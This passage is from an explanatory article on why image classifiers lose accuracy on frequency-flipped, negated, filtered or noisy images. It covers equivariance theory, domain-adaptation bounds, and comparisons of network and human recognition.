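In the dot product of a training image and a flipped picture, each coarse coefficient of one multiplies a fine coefficient of the other. Photographs have strong coarse coefficients and weak fine ones, so most of these products are small. For two uniform rows, the products sum to exactly zero, however bright the rows are. The dot products therefore contain little information about which training images the flipped picture resembles.

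A toy task from the same paper gives an extreme case of this. Every example has d entries, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of all new examples have a dot product of zero with everything in the training set. The classifier's answer on those examples can't depend on the label, so it is wrong half the time. The task has no spurious cue, since the only nonzero entry in each example defines the label.

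Experiments agree with the prediction that fully connected networks learn transformed data just as well. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, applied one fixed random reordering to the pixels of every training and test image. A fully connected network scored 59.3% on CIFAR-10 with or without the reordering, and 98.7% and 98.6% on MNIST. Ivan used the Adam optimizer, which is equivariant to reordering. Accuracy on individual CIFAR-10 classes varied, falling by 6.9 points for birds and rising by 4 for frogs. The theorem allows this variation because it equates distributions over training runs, not individual runs.

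*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports a similar test with random rotations of tabular data. The ResNets kept the same accuracy, while the accuracy of decision-tree methods fell below theirs.

### Negatives are the same kind of map

Taking a negative is not a linear map, because it turns a brightness of 0 into 1. But with brightness x measured from mid-grey, so that z = x − ½, the negative becomes

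(1 − x) − ½ = −(x − ½) = −z.

Changing the sign of every pixel preserves dot products, and doing it twice restores the original image, so everything above also applies to negatives. A fully connected network trained by gradient descent should learn negatives just as well as originals, and transfer should be equally good or bad from originals to negatives and from negatives to originals. For such a network, the theory predicts the same results for negatives as for frequency flips, even though people can read only the negatives.

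Many training programs centre images by subtracting the average brightness of the original dataset, which for MNIST is far below mid-grey because most pixels are black. If a program subtracts the same number from the negatives, they differ from the originals by a constant shift as well as a change of sign, so the theorem no longer applies exactly. Subtracting each version's own average avoids this problem.

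Negatives also show that transfer accuracy can vary widely without contradicting the theorem. A two-class linear classifier with no constant term reverses its answer when every pixel value changes sign. If it scores 95% on originals, it scores 5% on negatives, far below chance. A classifier that depends only on the strength of edges, not on which side is lighter, scores the same on both.

### Why convolutional networks are only partly covered

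The proof requires that, for every transformation of the images, the weights can be changed to keep the outputs the same. This is always possible in a fully connected layer because its weights can take any values. A convolutional layer must apply the same small filter at every position, and the weights needed to compensate for a general orthogonal transformation don't have that form.

Changing the sign of every weight in a filter gives another filter of the same size, so the general theorem of Li and colleagues also covers negatives for convolutional networks, provided that the starting weights are symmetric around zero and any padding at the image borders is mid-grey. This holds even for networks trained with Adam, because Adam is equivariant to sign changes.

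There is no such guarantee for the frequency flip. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained their networks with momentum and a penalty on squared weights, both of which the theorem allows, but the networks were convolutional, which it does not cover. On MNIST, the two transfer accuracies differ by about eight points for LeNet.

Convolutional networks work well on images partly because they lack orthogonal equivariance. An equivariant method can't treat natural images as more likely than versions of them rotated in pixel space, so learning one task is as hard as learning all its rotated copies. Li and colleagues constructed a task in which the label depends on whether the first or second half of the input has the larger sum of squares. Any orthogonally equivariant method needs at least on the order of d² examples to learn it, where d is the input dimension, while a suitable two-layer convolutional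 network needs a number that doesn't depend on d.

Convolutional networks can lose much of their accuracy without the natural arrangement of pixels. When Ivan reordered the pixels of CIFAR-10, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 57.3%, slightly below the fully connected network's.

In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) ranked directions in image space by how readily each architecture separates classes along them, then reversed the order of the CIFAR-10 images' components along those directions. Like the frequency flip, this is an orthogonal map that is its own inverse. Several convolutional networks still fitted the transformed training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower than on the original images.

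Equivariance alone can't explain why some lossless transformations make images much harder for convolutional networks to learn, while the frequency flip lowers their accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about two points.

### A flipped row is a sine series with alternating signs

One possible explanation comes from rewriting the flip. The following calculation is not from a published paper, but it needs only the DCT formula and a little trigonometry. Reversing the coefficients of a row of n pixels and transforming back gives

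x′ᵢ = Σₖ sₖ cₙ₋₁₋ₖ cos(π(2i + 1)k / 2n).

Let m = n − 1 − k, so that the original coefficients cₘ appear in their usual order. The angle inside the cosine becomes

π(2i + 1)/2 − π(2i + 1)(m + 1)/2n.

The cosine of the first term is always 0 and its sine is (−1)ⁱ. Using cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b,

x′ᵢ = (−1)ⁱ Σₘ sₙ₋₁₋ₘ cₘ sin(π(2i + 1)(m + 1) / 2n).

The sum uses the original coefficients, and the large ones still multiply slow waves, but the waves are now sines instead of cosines. The factor (−1)ⁱ flips the sign of every second pixel, which produces all the pixel-scale texture.

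For the uniform row (5, 5, 5, 5), the sum is the smooth arch (2.7, 6.5, 6.5, 2.7), and the alternating signs turn it into (2.7, −6.5, 6.5, −2.7). For (1, 1, 9, 9), the sum is (0.5, 1.3, 11.8, 4.9), which keeps the big jump between the second and third pixels. At the centre of a long row, each sine wave lines up with the cosine wave it replaces, and the two drift apart to about a quarter of a cycle at the ends.

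The same holds both horizontally and vertically in a whole image, so a flipped photograph is a distorted but mostly smooth picture multiplied by a checkerboard of plus and minus signs. Adjacent pixels stay adjacent, unlike in Ivan's reordered images.

A convolutional filter can largely absorb the checkerboard. If wₐ are the weights of a filter and y is the smooth row, then

Σₐ wₐ x′ᵢ₊ₐ = (−1)ⁱ Σₐ [(−1)ᵃ wₐ] yᵢ₊ₐ.

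Changing the sign of every second weight therefore gives a filter that responds to the flipped row as the original did to the smooth row, except that every second output has its sign reversed. The network can handle these reversals by learning pairs of opposite filters or by moving a filter two pixels at a time. If the random initial weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, the altered filter is as likely as the original, so it need not be any harder to learn.

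The same formula suggests why transfer fails. A filter that adds up neighbouring pixels responds strongly to a smooth area, but the alternating signs in a flipped image cancel most of the sum.

This account is a hypothesis, since it doesn't include evidence that trained networks contain such filters. One could test it by training a convolutional network on ordinary photographs multiplied by a checkerboard. If the account is right, the network should also lose little accuracy.

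### What a general bound on transfer guarantees

Equivariance relates one transfer accuracy to another without limiting either. A standard result from learning theory does limit how far accuracy can fall when the test images change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h with two possible answers, trained on a source distribution S and tested on a target distribution T. Their bound is

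ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the source and the target. H is the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. The middle term compares how often two classifiers in H disagree on each distribution:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 × the largest possible |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)|,

where h₁ and h₂ range over all of H. (The supremum, strictly speaking, if no pair reaches the maximum.) The last term, λ, is the smallest total error ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*) that any single classifier h\* in H can achieve on the two distributions together.

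The proof compares h with this best joint classifier, h\*. If h is wrong on a target image, then either h\* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d_HΔH. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

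The middle term, half the divergence, can reach 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing because an error rate can never exceed 1. This happens if H contains one classifier that perfectly detects which version an image comes from and another that always answers "original", since the two disagree on every flipped image and on no original. If the detector errs on 1% of each version, half the divergence is still at least 0.98. For two equally common classes, the bound is no better than guessing if the detector errs on 25% or less of each version.

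Such detectors should be easy to find. Comparing the energy in coarse and fine waves would separate most photographs from their flipped versions, and average brightness would separate MNIST digits from their negatives. Ben-David and colleagues recommend estimating a related divergence by training a classifier to tell the two distributions apart, which can be done without class labels.

If H is rich enough, the best joint error λ would be small, because a single classifier could detect the version, undo the flip if necessary, and then label the picture. A large λ therefore can't explain the failure. But training on originals alone doesn't favor that classifier over one that works only on originals. The bound also doesn't prove that transfer must fail, since it is only an upper limit on the error.

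The divergence depends on the set of classifiers as well as on the images. If every classifier in H gave the same answer to a picture and its negative, any two of them would disagree equally often on both versions. The divergence would then be zero and every classifier would transfer without losing accuracy, even though a person could easily tell the versions apart.

A real network can represent both classifiers that still work after such a change and classifiers that don't. Gradient descent tends to find simple rules, but the left-minus-right rule for four pixels is also simple, and the flip reduces its accuracy to chance. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether learners tend to find rules that still work after changes people ignore, so experiments are needed to find out.

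## Negatives and filtered images that people can still recognise

Two studies from 2017 tested networks only on changes that the researchers thought would leave images recognisable to people. Hosseini and colleagues used negatives, and Jo and Bengio used mildly filtered photographs and house numbers. They argued that a network that has learned what the objects look like should also recognise these images.

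### How much accuracy networks lose on negatives

Hosseini and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on MNIST, and small VGG networks of five to nine layers on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on negatives.

| Trained on | Network | Ordinary images | Negatives | Approximate transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 99.21% | 34.65% | 0.28 |
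| MNIST plus shifted and mirrored copies | LeNet-5 | 99.25% | 12.38% | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, 5 layers | 78.24% | 38.55% | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, 6 layers | 80.86% | 41.66% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, 7 layers | 82.78% | 45.51% | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, 8 layers | 83.17% | 46.16% | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, 9 layers | 84.01% | 47.88% | 0.51 |
| Traffic signs, colour | VGG, 8 layers | 98.54% | 12.66% | 0.09 |
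| Traffic signs, grey | VGG, 8 layers | 98.12% | 12.29% | 0.09 |

The ratios are approximate because calculating them exactly requires the accuracy of a network trained on negatives, which the study plots but does not give as a number. Accuracy on ordinary images is a reasonable substitute because, in theory, a convolutional network with suitable starting weights and padding learns negatives as well as originals.

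On CIFAR-10 and plain MNIST, accuracy falls sharply but stays above chance. The traffic-sign networks keep less than a tenth of their above-chance accuracy, though their 12.66% accuracy is still more than three times what guessing would give. Only the LeNet-5 trained with shifted and mirrored digits is practically at chance, about one point above the 11.35% it would get by always answering "1".

That last result surprised the researchers, who repeated the experiment several times and got similar scores. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that adding altered copies of the training images, which usually helps a network generalise, made this one fit ordinary images more closely. But some copies were mirrored, and a mirrored 2 is not a proper 2, so the copies also changed the task. The study did not test shifts alone. Accuracy on ordinary digits rose by 0.04 points, so testing only on those digits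 would not have revealed the problem.

### A network can fail on negatives without using a spurious cue

Every MNIST digit is light on dark, so the direction of the contrast is a surface regularity that doesn't help predict the digit. A network can still come to depend on it, as a small invented example shows.

The filter (−1, 2, −1) detects thin light lines. Sliding it along the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which contains one such line, gives the responses −1, 2 and −1. Most networks replace negative responses with zero before the next layer, which leaves (0, 2, 0), a single strong signal at the line. The negative of the row is (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). Its responses are 1, −2 and 1, which become (1, 0, 1), so the later layers receive two weak signals beside the line and nothing on it. Those layers could have learned correctly how strokes make up a 7 and still fail, because the strokes no longer reach them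 in the same form.

Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a remedy for exactly this problem. They replaced the first layer of a VGG network with units that compute

output = Σ_c α_c |w · (p_c − average of p_c)| + b,

where p_c is a small patch of colour channel c, w is a filter shared by all the channels, α_c is a positive weight for each channel and b is a constant. Taking a negative changes the sign of the term inside the bars, and the absolute value removes that sign. In the example above, both rows would give (1, 2, 1).

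The scores are averages over ten training runs of each network. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary VGG's accuracy fell from 82.8% on ordinary images to 32.7% on negatives, while the modified one's fell only from 77.5% to 76.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 fell from 52.4% to 11.6% and a modified one from 44.1% to 42.5%. Most of the loss on negatives therefore depends on how the first layer treats colour and the direction of contrast. Discarding this information lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 5 to 8 points, so the information does help a network label them.

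Some of that help may come from spurious cues. Le and Kayal found first-layer filters for plain green and plain blue. Green could help a network pick out frogs and deer, and blue could help it pick out birds, airplanes and ships, even though a blue background isn't part of what makes something a ship. But their units discard both absolute colour and the direction of contrast, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

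*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50 scored about 92% on CIFAR-10, 87.7% on greyscale versions and 62.8% on negatives. This suggests that missing colour is a minor problem compared with reversed colour and brightness. Reversing colours can also mislead a network in a way that removing them does not, because it turns a blue sky orange.

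The drop in accuracy varies a lot between networks. Le and Kayal's VGG and the eight-layer VGG of Hosseini and colleagues score almost the same on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but 32.7% and 46.2% on negatives. Le and Kayal's scores had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Does varied colour in the training images help?

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how much colour varies within each class. CIFAR-10 contains birds of many colours, which pushes a network to recognise birds of any colour. Traffic signs of one type all look alike, and MNIST digits are always light on dark. Colour images alone are not enough, since networks trained on colour traffic signs do as badly as those trained on grey ones.

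The explanation is plausible, but these datasets also differ in number of classes, backgrounds and object complexity. A better test changes only the colours. Le and Kayal did this for another purpose when they randomly shifted the colours of the training images. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 51.3% on CIFAR-10 negatives and from 11.6% to 19.7% on Tiny ImageNet negatives. More varied colour helps, but it leaves most of the drop in accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and well over half of it on CIFAR-10.

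*AutoAugment* (2018) describes a program that searches for the image alterations that most improve training. It often chose inversion, which turns an image into its negative, for the house-number photos in SVHN, but almost never for CIFAR-10. The paper's explanation is that a house number's colour matters less than how it differs from the background. Similarly, *TrivialAugment* (2021) found that a set of alterations without inversion worked very well for CIFAR-10 but not for SVHN. Both papers measured accuracy on ordinary test images, so they show where training on negatives helps, but not how well networks trained on ordinary images recognise negatives. The results also suggest that colour carries real information in CIFAR-10, even though it can vary within a class, as it does among birds.

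### How well people read negatives

Hosseini and colleagues checked that negatives remain readable by asking ten people to match traffic signs to their classes. The participants had a sheet with an example of each class and didn't know that some images would be negatives. On negatives, their accuracy fell from 98.48% to 97.31% for colour signs and from 98.00% to 96.41% for grey ones. The networks' accuracy fell by about 86 percentage points on the same kinds of image.

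Ten people are enough to show a difference this large, but they had an advantage over the network. They could look at a negative, realise that the colours were useless and compare its outline with the sheet. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with plain drawings of a diamond, an octagon and an upside-down triangle, each of which matches only one sign. The network could not adapt in this way because its filters were fixed before it saw a negative. The test therefore shows that people can still read the signs, but not that they had stored a better description of them beforehand.

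Jo and Bengio object that negatives are a poor test because people find them harder to recognise too. They quote *Recognition of Positive and Negative Bandpass-filtered Images* (Hayes, Morrone and Burr, 1986), which found that negatives containing coarse detail are harder to recognise than positives. But that study used photographs of faces, which are unusual, since other experiments found that reversing contrast made faces harder to match but made no difference for chairs or smooth artificial blobs.

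Contrast reversal can also make objects harder to recognise. *The role of surface pigmentation for recognition revealed by contrast reversal* reports that people did worse at matching a positive to a negative for both faces and invented objects called Greebles, especially when the surfaces had pigmentation. Preissig, Vuong and colleagues (2003), in *Recognition of familiar objects is impaired by contrast reversal*, found that people also had more trouble recognising familiar objects. Jo and Bengio's objection therefore has some force for CIFAR-10, where many of the objects are animals with patterned coats and Hosseini and colleagues did not test people, but little force for traffic signs, where people lost less than two points.

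### Jo and Bengio's alternative: filtered images

Jo and Bengio set three conditions for a good test transformation:

1. People can recognise the objects almost as well as before.
2. The altered images have clearly different surface statistics.
3. Networks lose a non-trivial amount of accuracy when they move between the versions.

The first two conditions make the test fair, but the third selects for transformations that hurt networks, since one that networks handled well would not count as good. The study can therefore show that some changes hurt networks while leaving images recognisable to people, but not how common such changes are.

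They trained ResNets with 92 and 200 layers on the unfiltered, low-pass filtered and randomly frequency-masked versions of each dataset, and also on all three versions together. Here are the CIFAR-10 results, converted from errors to accuracies, with transfer ratios in parentheses.

| Trained on | Layers | Tested on original | Tested on low-pass | Tested on random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 94.46% | 74.25% (0.78) | 87.69% (0.93) |
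| Original | 200 | 94.78% | 76.63% (0.80) | 88.74% (0.94) |
| Low-pass | 92 | 93.09% (0.98) | 92.09% | 81.55% (0.86) |
| Low-pass | 200 | 93.65% (0.99) | 92.93% | 82.91% (0.87) |
| Random mask | 92 | 92.88% (0.98) | 64.97% (0.67) | 93.24% |
| Random mask | 200 | 93.53% (0.99) | 65.81% (0.67) | 94.10% |
| All three | 92 | 94.15% | 92.11% | 93.26% |
| All three | 200 | 94.63% | 92.75% | 93.70% |

Networks trained on the original images score 18 to 20 points lower on low-pass images than on originals. For networks trained on randomly masked images, scores differ by 28 points between the best and worst test versions. These losses are large, but accuracy again stays far above chance. The lowest ratio in the table is 0.67, whereas the ratios for frequency-flipped CIFAR-10 were all about 0.

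The losses on SVHN are much smaller:

| Trained on | Layers | Tested on original | Tested on low-pass | Tested on random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 98.05% | 91.59% (0.96) | 97.32% (0.99) |
| Original | 200 | 98.12% | 91.69% (0.96) | 97.58% (0.99) |
| Low-pass | 92 | 96.50% (0.98) | 94.93% | 94.33% (0.96) |
| Low-pass | 200 | 96.44% (0.98) | 95.10% | 95.23% (0.97) |
| Random mask | 92 | 95.99% (0.98) | 88.10% (0.92) | 97.96% |
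| Random mask | 200 | 97.05% (0.99) | 90.15% (0.94) | 98.04% |
| All three | 92 | 97.89% | 94.94% | 97.85% |
| All three | 200 | 98.06% | 95.13% | 97.94% |

On SVHN, the 200-layer network trained on originals drops 6.4 points on low-pass images. Even a network trained on low-pass images scores 3 points below the original level, so nearly half of the drop reflects the difficulty of the blurred digits rather than a failure to transfer. On CIFAR-10, by the same calculation, difficulty accounts for less than 2 of the 18 points.

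Jo and Bengio conclude that more than doubling the depth has a negligible effect on the gaps. This holds for CIFAR-10, where the gap changes by at most about two points. For SVHN networks trained on randomly masked images, they list a gap of 7.89 points at both depths, but their error rates give 9.86 points for the shallower, 92-layer network, so depth helped a little. They trained each network from a single random seed, which makes differences this small hard to interpret. Hosseini and colleagues' shallow networks improved on negatives as their depth increased from five to nine layers, but they also improved on ordinary images.

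### Do the gaps show reliance on surface statistics?

Jo and Bengio read these results as evidence that networks "latch onto" the frequency statistics of their training images instead of learning abstract concepts. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) makes the milder claim that networks generalise partly by capturing what an image means and partly by using surface regularities. The milder claim fits the transfer ratios better, since a network that keeps 80% of its above-chance accuracy has learned something that the filter doesn't remove.

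Even the milder version does not easily explain why accuracy falls in only one direction. The frequency statistics of low-pass and original images differ by the same amount whichever set is used for training, so networks that needed familiar statistics should do badly in both directions. But networks trained on low-pass CIFAR-10 score slightly higher on the originals than on low-pass images, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Jo and Bengio take the good transfer to originals as a sign that filtering barely changes how the images look. The transfer is weak evidence about human vision, but it counts against the idea that a network simply depends on the statistics it was trained on.

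The loss of useful detail, which is how Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues account for the one-sidedness, explains the direction better.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, provide good evidence for this account. They trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested it with the same kind of low-pass filter at three strengths. They also trained a second ResNet-50 on ordinary images, but with a penalty whenever too much of its sensitivity was to medium or fine waves. (They measured sensitivity by how strongly the training loss responds to small changes in each wave.)

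| Network | Original | Radius 11 (37% of coefficients kept) | Radius 7 (15%) | Radius 5 (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| With penalty | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |

The score of 78.1% at radius 11 is close to Jo and Bengio's result for CIFAR-10 at the same radius. At radius 5, the ordinary network is not far above chance, but the network trained with the penalty still labels 78.3% of the images correctly, even though it never trained on filtered images. The coarse detail that remains is therefore enough to identify most of the objects, and the ordinary network fails because it has learned to depend on finer detail. That finer detail is useful on ordinary images, where the network trained with the penalty scores almost 8 points lower than the ordinary one.

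Jo and Bengio's radius is just above a steep drop in accuracy, which falls by more than 50 points between radius 11 and radius 7. Krishnamachari and colleagues did not test whether people could still recognise the filtered images, so it is unclear whether the lower scores are failures on readable images. Wang and colleagues also tried both of Jo and Bengio's filter types on CIFAR-10. Their ResNet-50 scored 62.4% with the radial mask and 43.0% with the random one. They show the masks in a picture but do not list the settings, so a stronger filter might explain the lower scores.

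Differences between datasets also fit the lost-detail account. Jo and Bengio blurred SVHN much more than CIFAR-10, yet the networks lost far less accuracy on it. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) found a likely reason in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks on images with more and more fine detail removed, and accuracy fell much more slowly for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. When they used high-pass filters, which remove coarse information instead, the pattern reversed. The information that identifies a house number is mostly coarse, so a network trained on house numbers probably relies less on the detail that a low-pass filter removes.

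Lost detail does not fully explain why networks misclassify low-pass images. Networks trained on randomly masked images do worse on low-pass images than networks trained on the originals (66% against 77% accuracy at 200 layers), even though the filter removes the same waves from the test images in both cases. The random mask deletes the same coarse waves from every training image, which might make a network rely more on fine ones, but none of these studies tested that.

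A network's sensitivity can also follow the statistics of its training images when it uses no spurious cue. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) offers one possible reason, which is weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. It predicts that networks become most sensitive to the waves that vary most between training images, and that the effect grows with depth and with the penalty. Informally, a feature with large values needs only small weights to influence the answer. In the experiments, networks trained on natural images were generally less sensitive to finer waves, while training on high-pass images changed the pattern. The rule is not universal, since Krishnamachari and colleagues found that their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was most sensitive to fine waves.

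Whether fine detail is a spurious cue depends on what the detail is. Fur texture is arguably part of what makes an animal a cat, while a pattern left by image compression is not. A low-pass filter removes both, so we can't tell from the loss of accuracy which the network was using.

### The missing comparison with people

The argument depends on people being able to recognise the objects in the filtered images. Jo and Bengio print examples in which most objects are easy to make out, but they did not ask anyone to label the images. Picking out a frog in a printed example is easier than labelling thousands of small photographs, some of which are hard even before filtering. According to *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018), people average 93.9% accuracy on the unfiltered test set, slightly below Jo and Bengio's networks.

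Without a matching figure for people on filtered images, we can't tell how much of the gap is specific to networks. People would have to lose about 18 points to match the 200-layer network on low-pass CIFAR-10, which seems unlikely for such a mild blur. On SVHN they would have to lose only about 6, which is quite possible with 94% of the coefficients removed. Larger experiments with other distortions have since measured people and networks on the same images.

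Jo and Bengio also concede that comparing networks with people is unfair, because people have seen objects in a wide range of lighting, from many viewpoints and partly hidden. This weakens their conclusion more than they acknowledge. People see blurred objects every day, at a distance or out of focus, so they may recognise a blurred cat because they have seen many of them, and not because their concept of a cat is more abstract than the network's.

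The results for networks trained on all three versions together suggest that experience can make a large difference. On both datasets and at both depths, these networks score within half a point of the network trained specifically on each version, although they were trained on three copies of every picture and, on CIFAR-10, for 120 passes instead of 100. The gap of 18 points on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 1.9, roughly the difference in difficulty between the versions.

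Jo and Bengio doubt that such a network has learned the concepts any better. They think it has probably gained only a superficial robustness to these particular filters, and they expect that some new alteration would produce a new gap. They compare this to adversarial training, where training on one kind of adversarial image doesn't protect a network against all the others. Their experiment can't settle the question, because they tested the combined network only on the three versions it had trained on.

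## Comparisons with human observers on noise, blur and other distortions

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, measured how well people recognise photographs under twelve kinds of distortion, in 82,880 laboratory trials. Jo and Bengio did not measure this for their filtered photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on most of the distortions and tested them on the others, so readers can compare people with networks and networks with each other.

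### Giving people and networks the same task

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which few people can name. Geirhos and colleagues therefore grouped some of the classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair and bottle. People answered by clicking one of 16 icons. For a network, the researchers added the probabilities it gave to the ImageNet classes in each category and took the category with the highest total as its answer. With 16 equally common categories, chance accuracy is 6.25%.

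On each trial, people saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of random noise, called a mask, for another 200. They then had 1.5 seconds to respond. The networks process a picture in a single pass from input to output, while the brain also sends signals back from later areas to earlier ones. With unlimited time, people could form a guess about a noisy picture and check it against the details. The short exposure and the mask limit this kind of processing as far as possible.

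Nobody saw the same photograph twice within an experiment, so people could not identify a distorted picture by remembering a clearer version. A dark room and a chin rest kept the viewing conditions constant. Each experiment had only three to six observers, but each of them completed more than 1,100 trials. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the ready-made networks had already been trained on the undistorted versions, which if anything gave them an advantage.

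### Standard networks lose accuracy faster

The researchers tested VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The networks did about as well as people on greyscale pictures and on pictures with reversed colours but unchanged brightness. People were slightly better at low contrast and clearly better with random noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and three kinds of warping called eidolons.

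One of the distortions is relevant to Jo and Bengio's idea that networks rely on frequency statistics. It replaced each picture's frequency spectrum with the average across all the pictures and left the positions of the waves unchanged. A network that classified pictures mainly by their individual spectra should have done very badly, but people beat the networks only by a small margin. The networks could still have depended on the average spectrum, because the distorted pictures kept it.

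*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gives exact figures for uniform noise. The researchers reduced greyscale photographs to 30% contrast and added a random amount between −w and w to each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much of the above-chance accuracy remained under mild noise.

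| | No noise | w = 0.1 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% | 0.45 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% | 0.37 |
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% | 0.20 |

Even without noise, people misidentified almost a fifth of the pictures, more than VGG-16 did. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability, and these figures illustrate why one should measure people's accuracy instead of assuming it. VGG-16 also did better at 1% contrast, where it still identified 17.5% of the pictures while people were at chance.

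The networks' errors were also less varied than people's. With strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost everything a bottle, while people still used all 16 categories fairly evenly.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Next, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each distortion except the eidolons, which took too long to generate. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. This shows that the distorted pictures contain enough information to identify the objects, and that a standard network can learn to use it.

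Training on one distortion slightly improved accuracy on a few others and reduced it on some. Most strikingly, networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random fraction of the pixels pure black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. Both sets of pictures were in greyscale at 30% contrast, so only the noise differed.

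More varied training did not solve the problem. The researchers trained two more networks on a mixture of eight distortions, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks did well on everything they had trained on, but scored only about 11% to 14% on the missing noise. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Using 70% as the comparison, the transfer ratio is between

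(11 − 6.25) / (70 − 6.25) ≈ 0.07 and (14 − 6.25) / (70 − 6.25) ≈ 0.12.

The true ratios are slightly lower, because the specialised networks scored above 70%. These ratios are much closer to the near-zero ratios for frequency-flipped CIFAR-10 than to Jo and Bengio's 0.8 for mildly blurred photographs.

The strength of the noise may matter a lot. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training a ResNet-50 with carefully chosen amounts of Gaussian noise made it much better at handling corruptions it had not trained on. They note that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. At the strongest setting, w = 0.9, about 44% of pixels went beyond the brightness range and were set to pure black or white. But Rusak and colleagues also started from a trained network and added noise to only half of the training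 images, so strength may not be the only reason for the different results, and their findings do not explain why training on noise failed to help with other distortions in the 2018 experiment.

### What people add to the argument

The specialised networks show that noisy pictures contain enough information to identify the objects, but not that a system could use it without training on that kind of noise. The human results are evidence that this is possible, because people can recognise many of the objects even under distortions they have never encountered in that exact form, such as random shifts in the positions of a picture's waves. There is no comparable evidence for frequency-flipped images.

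Geirhos and colleagues did not formally test people on salt-and-pepper noise either, but informal comparisons suggested to them that people would handle it about as well as uniform noise. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) later tested 48 children and three adults on pictures with up to 35% of the pixels turned black or white. Even the youngest, aged four to six, were very robust to distortions and outperformed networks trained on ImageNet.

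### The two noises differ more than they seem to

Two kinds of noise can look similar and change an image by a similar amount overall, but still be different. At 30% contrast, every pixel starts with a brightness between 0.35 and 0.65. Uniform noise with w = 0.35 changes pixels by a typical amount (the root mean square) of 0.35/√3, or about 0.20. Salt-and-pepper noise that replaces 20% of the pixels changes a mid-grey area by a typical amount of 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.22.

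But salt-and-pepper noise leaves 80% of the pixels intact, and the damaged ones are easy to identify because no original pixel is pure black or white. A network could deal with this noise very well by learning to ignore the black and white pixels and fill the gaps from their neighbours. This would not help with the uniform noise, which changes every pixel but produces no pure black or white ones at this setting.

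This explains the opposite direction less well. A network trained on uniform noise could learn to average neighbouring pixels, and averaging nine of them cuts the noise to a third. Averaging would also cut salt-and-pepper noise to a third, while reducing the contrast by a fifth. Such a network should transfer reasonably well, at least at this noise level, but the actual network scored close to chance. Geirhos and colleagues did not examine which rules their networks had learned.

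People may also be poor judges of how similar two noises are. In *DistortBench* (2026), three people tried to name the distortion in each picture. Their majority answer was right for only 6 of 16 pictures with white noise and 3 of 6 with impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise. These samples are tiny, and naming a distortion is a different task from recognising an object through it. Still, noises that people struggle to name can have very different statistics, so a change that looks small to people may be large for a network.

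### Does a lifetime of viewing explain the difference?

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) make the same point as Jo and Bengio, that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to an experiment, while a network usually learns from one set of images. Training a network on eight artificial distortions makes up for little of that difference.

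Huber and colleagues tested whether robustness comes from gradually accumulating experience by studying 146 children aged four to fifteen. If it does, young children should be much less robust than adults. The researchers found that four- to six-year-olds were already highly robust, and estimated that children need relatively few images compared with networks.

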